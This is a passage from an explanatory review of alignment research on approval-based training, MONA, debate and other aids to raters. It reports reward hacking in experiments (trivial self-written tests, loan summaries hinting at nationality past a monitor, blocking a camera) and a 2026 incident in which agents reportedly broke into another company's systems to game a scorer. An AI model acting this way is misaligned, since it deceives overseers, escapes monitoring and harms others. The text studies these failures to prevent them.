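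Outcome reward may do little to make reasoning more faithful, because it depends on the answer. Pavel Izmailov, a co-author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* who works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to reason faithfully. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks could make matters worse. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on a model's reasoning may limit its accuracy and encourage it to hide its intentions. That is one argument for training a separate translator. A translator can make answers easier to check, but it leaves the original reasoning just as hard to read, so the model is no easier to monitor.

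## When does penalizing the unfamiliar make a system safer?

Penalizing strategies that raters don't understand makes a system safer when the reward can be wrong and a bad strategy would do much more harm than a good one would do good. Some safety researchers therefore favor the approval-based training that Silver and Sutton object to. They accept that an agent trained this way will miss some excellent strategies. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running programs or sending emails, instead of giving a single answer.)

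The main concern is reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behavior the designers would reject if they understood it. Checking results prevents this only if the check covers everything the designers care about. The result of a Go game meets this condition, but a company's profit doesn't, because an agent can also make money by fraud.

### Choosing actions by approval

In 2014, Paul Christiano, lead author of the early study of learning from comparisons, proposed what he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, whereas an agent with the goal of winning would play the moves most likely to win.

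Christiano acknowledged that this limits the agent, since an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer. He thought the limit worthwhile because mistakes would do less damage. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does mediocre work and people soon notice. By contrast, a capable agent given slightly the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because its developers would change the goal if they found out. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* adds that an approval-directed agent would almost automatically follow its user's instructions even when it thought it had a better idea. Christiano also wanted developers to start with simple agents and overseers and improve both together, and he didn't expect the overseer to remain an unaided person.

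The research organization Ought (2022) made a related case for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. A developer could likewise train an AI business adviser to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools for examining them, rather than reward decisions that look good in hindsight given the company's returns. Ought prefers this approach because it works for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead, where results come too late to learn from, and because it leaves no outcome measure for the system to game.

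But rating each step isn't enough by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to take steps that look good to a rater and also set up a later cheat.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose removing that later credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in situation $s_i$ learns to choose the action

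$$a_i = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \Big)$$

Here $r(s_i,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ now, and the sum adds up the rewards for all later actions until the task ends at step $T$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. Myopic, or short-sighted, optimization drops the sum:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \; r(s_i,a)$$

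This agent has no reason to prepare for anything, so MONA adds a rater's forecast:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \big( r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a) \big)$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$, and the approval $r^A$ is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the rater can see why each step is useful. The rater has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

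This removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn the high reward. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and a rater checks only that the tests are correct. Thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.1. The program would then pass 60% of the thorough tests, for a reward of 0.6, or all of the trivial ones, for a reward of 1. Ordinary training uses the totals, 0.7 and 1.1, so it favors trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 0.1 either way, so it doesn't favor trivial tests even though the rater still doesn't detect the cheat.

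MONA doesn't help when a single action is enough to cheat. In the same task, the agent could write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers, or it could mislead the rater about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof concerns what training encourages, so a MONA agent might still carry out a longer hack by accident or because of habits from earlier training.

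*MONA three month later*, a follow-up from the MONA team, points out that RLHF already works much like this, because raters usually judge one chatbot response at a time. But if the whole response is one step, a misleading proof is a single-step hack no matter how many lines it has.

### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a version of the programming task, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each simple Python problem, the model wrote ten tests. Another copy of Flash scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed. The score for the tests also counted toward the reward, with a tenth as much weight. To check whether the programs worked, the researchers ran 10 to 20 separate tests per problem that did not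 affect the reward. They trained ten models with each method, using the same rewards for both.

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than the MONA models, but their programs did worse on the separate tests. They learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, such as tests that all had the same answer, which a trivial program could pass. Models in both groups tried this cheat during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

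This is evidence about correct answers because the separate tests checked the programs, but the task was designed to produce the failure. Flash was already good at these problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways. *MONA three month later* reports that in early versions of the task, the model rarely tried any reward hack, and ordinary training was safe too. The task also didn't include a good strategy that the rater couldn't understand, so the experiment shows a benefit of MONA but doesn't measure how much performance is lost by discouraging such strategies.

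The other two tasks had similar results. In one, Flash rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewritten text. With MONA, decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

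In the remaining task, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval very noisy, letting the agent optimize a few steps ahead could still produce good performance without hacking.

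### Exploits that look ordinary

In the programming and loan tasks, the harmful steps looked normal. A rater who preferred typical text would not have objected to a few simple tests or a slightly negative summary. MONA prevented these hacks by excluding the later reward, and it didn't need to make the model's writing more conventional.

So a preference for familiar wording probably adds little safety. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is also a poor substitute for MONA. Farquhar and colleagues point out that distance from the earlier model isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is, how hard it is to supervise, or how surprising it is. MONA instead withholds credit for benefits that the rater can't foresee. If someone solves the ants puzzle by ignoring the collisions and explains why this works, a rater who follows the explanation can approve it, so MONA need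 not discourage the method.

How much MONA restricts an agent depends on how the rater decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to decide, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The right-hand column shows what each would mean for unusual actions.

| Basis for the rater's approval | Unusual actions that can earn approval |
|---|---|
| How the rater would finish the task after this action | Those that fit into a plan the rater could carry out |
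| How useful the action seems, if the agent carries on | Those whose purpose the rater can see |
| The forecast of a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor expects to score well, perhaps by cheating |
| The result when the rater finishes the task in a simulator | Those that lead the rater to a good score, even unknowingly |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly anything that scores well in the simulator |
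| The real result | Anything that scores well, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second kind of approval. When the researchers instead let a fixed model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. Waiting for the final score would help raters in Go, but in the loan task cheating raised that score, so approval based on the score also rewarded cheating.

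There has been little follow-up work on MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that an ordinary agent hacked the camera task 91.5% of the time and a MONA agent never did, but these figures come from data released by the original team. Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect approval with approval from simple learned models. One model estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behavior, another estimated how likely it was to be part of the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained this way never hacked the task, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent.

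That result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. No independent team appears to have repeated the language model experiments.

### A discovery or an exploit?

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with MONA won't learn harmful strategies that people can't understand, but also won't learn "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". A move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited, except where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable.

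Suppose an agent's strategy scores highly and nobody can see why. It may be a discovery, or it may exploit a mistake in the reward. Let $p$ be the probability that the strategy is good, $G$ the gain from adopting it if it is, and $L$ the loss if it isn't, both measured against keeping the familiar strategy. Adopting it is worthwhile on average if

$$pG - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

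$p$ must exceed 50% if the loss equals the gain, and 90% if the loss is nine times the gain.

When a Go program is training, a bad move loses one game out of millions, so $L$ is close to zero and almost any chance of a discovery is worth taking. Even in a match, where a blunder might lose a game that a brilliant move would have won, the threshold is only around 50%. And $p$ is high for a strategy that keeps winning, because the rules define winning exactly. Penalizing unfamiliar moves in Go therefore makes the program weaker and adds almost no safety.

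Suppose an agent manages a company's servers and proposes a change that nobody understands. If it works, the company saves $10,000. If it doesn't, the company loses data worth $990,000. The change is worth making only if it has a more than 99% chance of working.

A high score alone may leave $p$ far below that level. Suppose an agent tries 10,000 unfamiliar strategies, of which 10 are real discoveries. All 10 score highly, but so does one in 1,000 of the others, which adds about 10 exploits. A high-scoring strategy is then about as likely to be an exploit as a discovery. If each exploit does nine times as much harm as a discovery does good, adopting all 20 gains $10G$ and loses $90G$. To bring $p$ up to 90%, the scoring program could give a high score to only about one bad strategy in 9,000. Training makes this harder still, because once an exploit scores highly, reinforcement learning makes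 the agent use it more often.

Raters' scores need to reflect the size of the possible loss too. Christiano gave the example of an agent that is deciding whether to drive across a bridge, estimates a 1% chance that it will collapse, and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing, so the ratings would teach it to cross. But if a collapse would be 1,000 times as bad as missing the chance to cross, the agent should cross only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the bridge will hold.

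The formula also implies that developers can accept many more unusual strategies where they can test them safely or undo them. If the company backs up its data, so that a failed change costs $10,000 instead of $990,000, the threshold falls from 99% to 50%.

### Measurements that agents can manipulate

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued against relying on outcomes in a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton. In his view, a capable enough agent would find harmful ways to improve any real-world measurement they chose to reward. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness, for example, might force the user to exercise. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count. Byrnes answers that this won't help if every available combination of measurements rewards something dangerous.

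He expects developers to keep such failures under control for a while by noticing bad behavior and changing the reward. He argues that this stops working once agents can anticipate the correction and plan around it.

Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that people don't understand, while the MONA team treats them as a danger. He thinks both are describing the same strategies, which make an agent more capable and less safe. But he finds MONA too limiting, and he thinks AI with fully general abilities will probably need long-term goals. His reply therefore supports the warning about outcome rewards more than the use of approval as a remedy. He offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, and it concerns future agents that learn mainly from experience. He considers today's language models less worrying in this respect because they take most of their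 behavior from human writing.

An incident in July 2026 suggests the danger isn't confined to the distant future. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the same investigation, in which Redwood Research took part, and describes a coordinated effort over several days to get the scoring program to accept cheats.

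The strategy could have improved a test score, but it harmed another company, so the threshold for accepting such a strategy would be very high. However, this happened in an evaluation, and neither account establishes that outcome-rewarded training caused the behavior or that MONA would have prevented it. The incident does weaken the assumption that current agents can do only limited harm, which is one reason for not using MONA.

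### Raters who approve the wrong thing

Approval also rewards actions that only look good. A chatbot can earn a high rating in one step by agreeing with a user's mistake, and MONA does not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for raters to evaluate accurately, which might mean very small steps for a very capable agent. They also recommend combining MONA with other methods that help raters catch single-step hacks. Letting the agent explain an action before the rater judges it could help good unusual ideas win approval, but they warn that it could also make single-step hacking more likely.

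The threshold applies to familiar strategies too. If 80% of ordinary-looking actions are good, and a bad one does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, ordinary-looking actions also fall short of the required 90%. A rater who approved all of them and rejected everything strange would still cause losses on average. Penalizing the unfamiliar makes a system safer only if familiarity predicts well enough which actions are harmful, and it becomes a worse predictor if an agent learns to make harmful actions look ordinary.

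Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* lists another objection, that approval-directed decisions are never better than the overseer's judgement. A theorem in the MONA paper is less pessimistic. If the approval for each action exactly equals the average score an expert would get by taking over afterward, a perfectly trained MONA agent would do at least as well as the expert. It could do better, because it would choose the action with the highest forecast score at every step. However, this requires accurate forecasts. If an expert underestimates the position that follows an unusual move, the agent learns to avoid the move, as Silver and Sutton fear.

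### Falling behind less cautious developers

Even if approval makes a system safer, developers may not want to give up performance for it. Ought concedes that optimizing a whole system for its results can almost always improve any single measure the developer tracks, and notes that systems trained this way replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. It therefore expects strong pressure to optimize most systems for outcomes.

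This pressure could lead to unsafe choices. Suppose a strategy's possible loss is nine times its possible gain, $G$, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss and keep all of the gain. Society should adopt the strategy only if it is more than 90% likely to be good. The developer would lose only $0.9G$, so its threshold is $0.9/1.9$, or about 47%. A strategy with a 60% chance of being good would therefore benefit the developer on average but leave everyone else much worse off. Competition adds to the pressure, because a developer who turns down a good strategy may lose customers to one who accepts it.

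Supervising the process doesn't always make a system less capable. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on step-by-step marks was more reliable in mathematics, and suggested that the method might be both "more performant and more aligned" than supervising outcomes. It cautioned that nobody knew how far this would apply outside mathematics. Mathematics is a favorable case because a rater can often check a step without seeing where it leads.

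Ought thinks that laws on algorithmic transparency or changing norms might strengthen the case for supervising process, and that problems with early advanced systems would probably persuade people to switch to it for the most important uses. Ought wanted researchers to develop good enough methods before those problems arose, so that people would be able to switch.

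## Can raters be helped to recognize a correct unusual answer?

Several kinds of help make raters more accurate, but no published experiment appears to have tested any of them specifically on correct answers that use unusual methods. The most similar experiments measure how often raters accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Good help raises the first rate without raising the second.

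False acceptances matter a lot here because most unusual answers may be wrong. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 strange-looking answers were correct, and the rater rejected all 100. If a remedy leads the rater to accept 60% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, training gains 18 correct answers and 7 wrong ones. If the rater accepts 60% of both, training gains the same 18 correct answers but 42 wrong ones.

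### Critiques written by a model

A second model can look for mistakes in an answer and report them to the rater. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes earlier work in which such critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. It also suggests that finding a flaw in a wrong statement may often be easier than verifying a correct one. If so, critiques should mainly keep raters from accepting wrong answers. They help a correct unusual answer only when the critic looks for flaws and reports that it found none.

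*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured the effect of critiques on correct and wrong answers separately, with models as judges. A strong model attempted programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The same model then critiqued each solution, saying whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of solutions the judge accepted when it saw one critique with the solution, compared with the solution alone.

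| Critic | Judge | Task | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +3.4 | −0.6 |

The Gemini judge got substantially better at both accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones. The larger Qwen judge improved almost entirely by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Opus 4.5 had rejected many correct solutions when it saw them alone. The critique corrected much of this but also made it accept more wrong solutions. The gain outweighs the loss if half the solutions are correct. If only one in five were correct, the judge would accept about 6.7 more correct solutions and 6.8 more wrong ones per 100 solutions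 judged.

In the last two pairs, the critique made little difference. Elasky and colleagues propose that a critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checks the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge checked the solution in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% of them with one. Five pairs are too few to establish the rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable.

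In the ants puzzle, a critic might object that "ignore the collisions" breaks the rule that the ants turn round. A judge who repeats this objection without testing it will reject a correct answer. The judge can see that the shortcut works by trying it with two ants.

In the successful pairs, the judges became about as accurate as their critics, so they probably adopted some of the critics' mistakes. Most of those mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions rather than invented objections, which is mildly encouraging for unusual answers. But a critic biased against unfamiliar methods could pass that bias on to the judge.

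Asking a judge to be tough can also lead it to reject correct answers. Under the original instructions, judges had to treat the solver's defense as biased and work through an example themselves. In some cases where both debaters correctly supported a solution, the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them with counterexamples it had made up, often with arithmetic errors. Simpler instructions made this judge more accurate when there was no critic, but they made the gpt-oss judge less accurate, perhaps partly because more of its verdicts were in an unusable format.

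People can also critique the critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people who critiqued a small model's answers to Chinese university entrance mathematics questions were 53% accurate, compared with 46% for the model's original answers. When people judged critiques of critiques, accuracy was 56%. These figures combine accepting wrong answers with rejecting correct ones, so they can't show whether people rejected fewer correct answers.

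### Debate about unfamiliar facts

Debate gives each of two competing answers an advocate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

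In the debate group, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The judges had to choose one of two statements, so whenever they were wrong they rejected a true statement and accepted a false one, and debate reduced both errors. The true statements were facts, though unfamiliar to many of the judges. An unusual mathematical method may be harder to defend in a few hundred words.

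*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single advocate lowered it by 1.3%.

Debate was less reliable with model judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, it chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterward. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. So a model rater with a conventional but mistaken belief may reject a correct answer more often after reading arguments for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it began with a false belief.

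Adding more judges helps if they make different mistakes. Weighting votes by people's confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, and discussion after the debate added no further improvement. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges given the true belief abandoned the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those given the false belief adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with minority judges abandoning the correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopting it 27.8% of the time. To protect a correct minority view, a panel probably needs members that differ in more than their instructions.

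Developers can also use debate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a version in which one player offers a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and a judge gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues call their results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on a model's ratings. This is progress in preventing judges from accepting wrong answers, but it doesn't show that unusual correct answers fare better. Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training against a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

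### Explanations that inform or persuade

People can find wrong answers more convincing than correct ones when neither comes with an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed with 67.2% of a model's correct answers and 78.2% of its wrong ones. The researchers caution against generalizing from this gap because they chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, but it does show what can happen when the right answer is counterintuitive.

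A good explanation can reduce both errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested four kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

| What people saw | Agreed with correct predictions | Corrected wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
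| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On LSAT questions, people shown a language model's explanation rejected only 10.8% of correct predictions, down from 37.5%, but they still failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions. LSAT questions usually contain all the information needed to answer them, so readers can check an explanation against the question. Checking is harder when an explanation relies on facts or methods the reader doesn't know.

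On the ARC puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that the solver's explanation helped judges recognize correct rules but also made them endorse more wrong ones. A critic's opening statement counteracted the second effect by giving judges another rule to consider or a specific inconsistency to check.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. They told participants only that the model was usually correct, and had half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. If a model is right three times out of four, a 3-point drop in people's accuracy when it is right cancels a 9-point gain when it is wrong.

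Letting raters do more research doesn't always help either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who investigated the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

The models in these studies weren't learning from the participants' reactions. Training on approval could teach models to persuade instead of inform, as it did with the provers rewarded only by a verifier's score. This could happen even if a separate model wrote the explanations.

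### Ratings after the consequences

Raters who have seen the result don't have to predict it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this hindsight feedback and tested it mainly on shopping advice. Their training process had four steps:

1. A simulated shopper asks a chatbot about three products whose details only the chatbot can see.
2. The shopper buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether a television has the 8K resolution the shopper wanted.
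4. A model playing the shopper compares this interaction with another one, taking the outcomes into account, and the chatbot learns from the comparison.

The difference from ordinary ratings lies in whose beliefs about the world determine the reward. In simplified form,

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world and $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the user in that state. The average on the left uses the rater's beliefs $b$ after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise its reward by making those beliefs too optimistic. The average on the right uses a separate simulator's beliefs $w$. If the simulator never sees what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't raise the reward by misleading it. Replacing $b$ with $w$ could also help a correct unusual answer when the rater's beliefs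 are too pessimistic.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each decision scored −1 if the product lacked a required feature, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on price, if the product was suitable.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| User's rating before seeing the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
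| User's rating after seeing the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, although one gave much worse advice. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate approval in this setting. The evidence mostly concerns wrong advice that people accept, such as false claims about a television's resolution, rather than correct but unusual advice that they reject.

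Hindsight may do much less to correct false rejections. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone who turned down good advice never learned that it was good. In ordinary life, too, people rarely see the results of plans they didn't follow. A simulator could show raters what would have happened, but only if it accurately predicts the results of unusual advice. If its predictions are as pessimistic as the raters', it may simulate a failure that seems to confirm their doubts.

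Using consequences to judge answers also removes some of MONA's protection, which comes from basing approval on the rater's judgment without observed outcomes. The model again gets credit for later benefits that the rater couldn't foresee, whether they come from a discovery like move 37 or from a harmful exploit.

Hiding the chatbot's words from the simulator doesn't solve this problem. It prevents the chatbot from gaining by misdescribing a television, but an agent that acts in the world can affect the outcome directly. A simulation of the agent's plan has to include its actions, and those actions may exploit whatever the simulator fails to measure.

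### Proofs and tests in place of raters

On some tasks, developers can avoid relying on raters' tastes. A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts every correct, complete formal proof and rejects almost all incorrect ones, as long as the formal statement matches the intended problem. Someone still has to check that it does. A correct argument in ordinary language also gets no reward until someone translates it into the formal language, and this may be harder for an unusual argument.

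Executable tests are easier to write but less exact. In an audit of BigCodeBench by Elasky and colleagues, an automated review flagged at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140 Python programming tasks. The flagged problems included 552 ambiguous specifications, 358 faulty tests and 243 cases where the tests were too weak. Faulty tests and ambiguous specifications can cause correct programs to fail, especially those based on a reasonable but less common reading of the task. One forecasting task, for instance, doesn't specify a setting of the forecasting model, and its tests mark genuine forecasts as errors.

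Debates helped find these problems, because a solver could defend a valid program that failed a mistaken test. When the researchers revised the tests, they kept a new test only if the reference solution passed it. Such a test could still reject a correct program with a different design, so checking new tests against several different designs would be safer.

### Favoring good but rare answers in training

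If raters prefer typical text, developers could try to subtract that preference from the reward. Using the earlier formula for typicality bias, the corrected reward would be

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is an estimate of the true bias $\alpha$. The exponent on the reference model's probability then becomes $1 + (\alpha - \hat\alpha)/\beta$.

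In the earlier example, two equally good answers have shares of 90% and 10%. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect estimate of $\alpha$ keeps the unusual answer at 10%, while an estimate of 0.4 reduces it to 1.2% and an estimate of 0.6 raises it to 50%. The correction is therefore very sensitive to errors in the estimate when the penalty is weak. It also raises the reward of rare wrong answers, and nothing offsets this where raters can't tell right from wrong.

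Another approach changes which answers the model learns from. Developers sample many answers to a prompt, then choose a rare one that scored well as the winner and a common one that scored badly as the loser. *Diverse Preference Optimization* by Lanchantin and colleagues works roughly this way. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) lists it among several training methods for variety.

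This can preserve unusual answers that raters already like, but not a correct answer that they score badly, because that answer will never win. The rewards for rare proofs and strategies described earlier avoided this problem because an automatic check had already identified the correct answers. Developers who use raters instead of such a check would first need better ratings.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

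Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no retraining. They ask the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly, without reducing factual accuracy.

Most of this benefit may come from asking for many answers. Liu and colleagues compared the method with a prompt that asked for all possible answers. They scored each set of answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. For questions with a fixed list of answers, such as naming a country in North America, the score is the share of all correct answers that were found. The table gives the scores for 50 generated answers.

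| Prompt | Fixed list, Llama 8B | Fixed list, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| List all answers with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' original prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Adding probabilities to the simple request helped slightly in one case and hurt in the other three. The original prompt did worse than the simple request in all four cases. The fixed-list questions are about correct answers, but they are easy, and naming more countries is quite different from finding an unusual proof.

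Asking for many answers at once also lowers their quality. On real user requests, models produced an average of 13.7 distinct answers out of 50 when asked for one at a time, and 27.8 when asked to list them all. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and answers later in a list tended to be worse. A reward model assigned these scores, so some of the decline could reflect a bias against unusual answers.

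A longer list of answers may include a correct unusual one that raters would otherwise never see. But it doesn't help them recognize that the answer is correct, and it gives them more wrong answers to sort through. The method is therefore more useful with a proof checker, a good set of tests or a capable critic.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it needs | Error it reduces | Error it may increase | How well researchers have tested it |
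|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique by a model | A critic better than the rater, and a rater who checks its claims | Mainly false acceptance, sometimes false rejection | False rejection if the critic distrusts unusual methods; false acceptance for some judges | Separate error rates for five pairs of models, on code and puzzles |
| Debate | Capable advocates for both answers | Both, when people judge unfamiliar facts | Both, with some model raters | Tests with people on two kinds of factual claims; mixed results with models |
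| Explanation | Claims that the rater can check | Both, on LSAT questions | False acceptance if the explanation merely persuades | Separate error rates for people, but not after training on their approval |
| Hindsight feedback | Real outcomes or an accurate simulator | Mainly false acceptance of misleading advice | False acceptance of exploits with good measured results | Simulated training and a study with 200 people; false rejection not measured |
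| Formal proof | A formal statement that matches the problem | Both, for complete formal proofs | False acceptance if the statement is wrong | Exact checks within mathematics; little evidence on translating unusual arguments |
| Executable tests | Tests that cover the task and allow different designs | Both, if the tests are good | Either, if the tests are faulty or weak | Wide use, but one audit flagged problems in 57% of tasks |
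| Preference training for rare answers | Ratings that already recognize good rare answers | Neither directly; it keeps approved rare answers available | False acceptance if it rewards rarity too strongly | Aimed mainly at variety; no clear test on correct answers that raters dislike |
| Several answers with probabilities | A reliable way to choose among them | Neither directly; it offers more candidates | False acceptance if raters can't sort the longer list | Gains in variety over direct prompting, but no consistent gain over asking for many answers |
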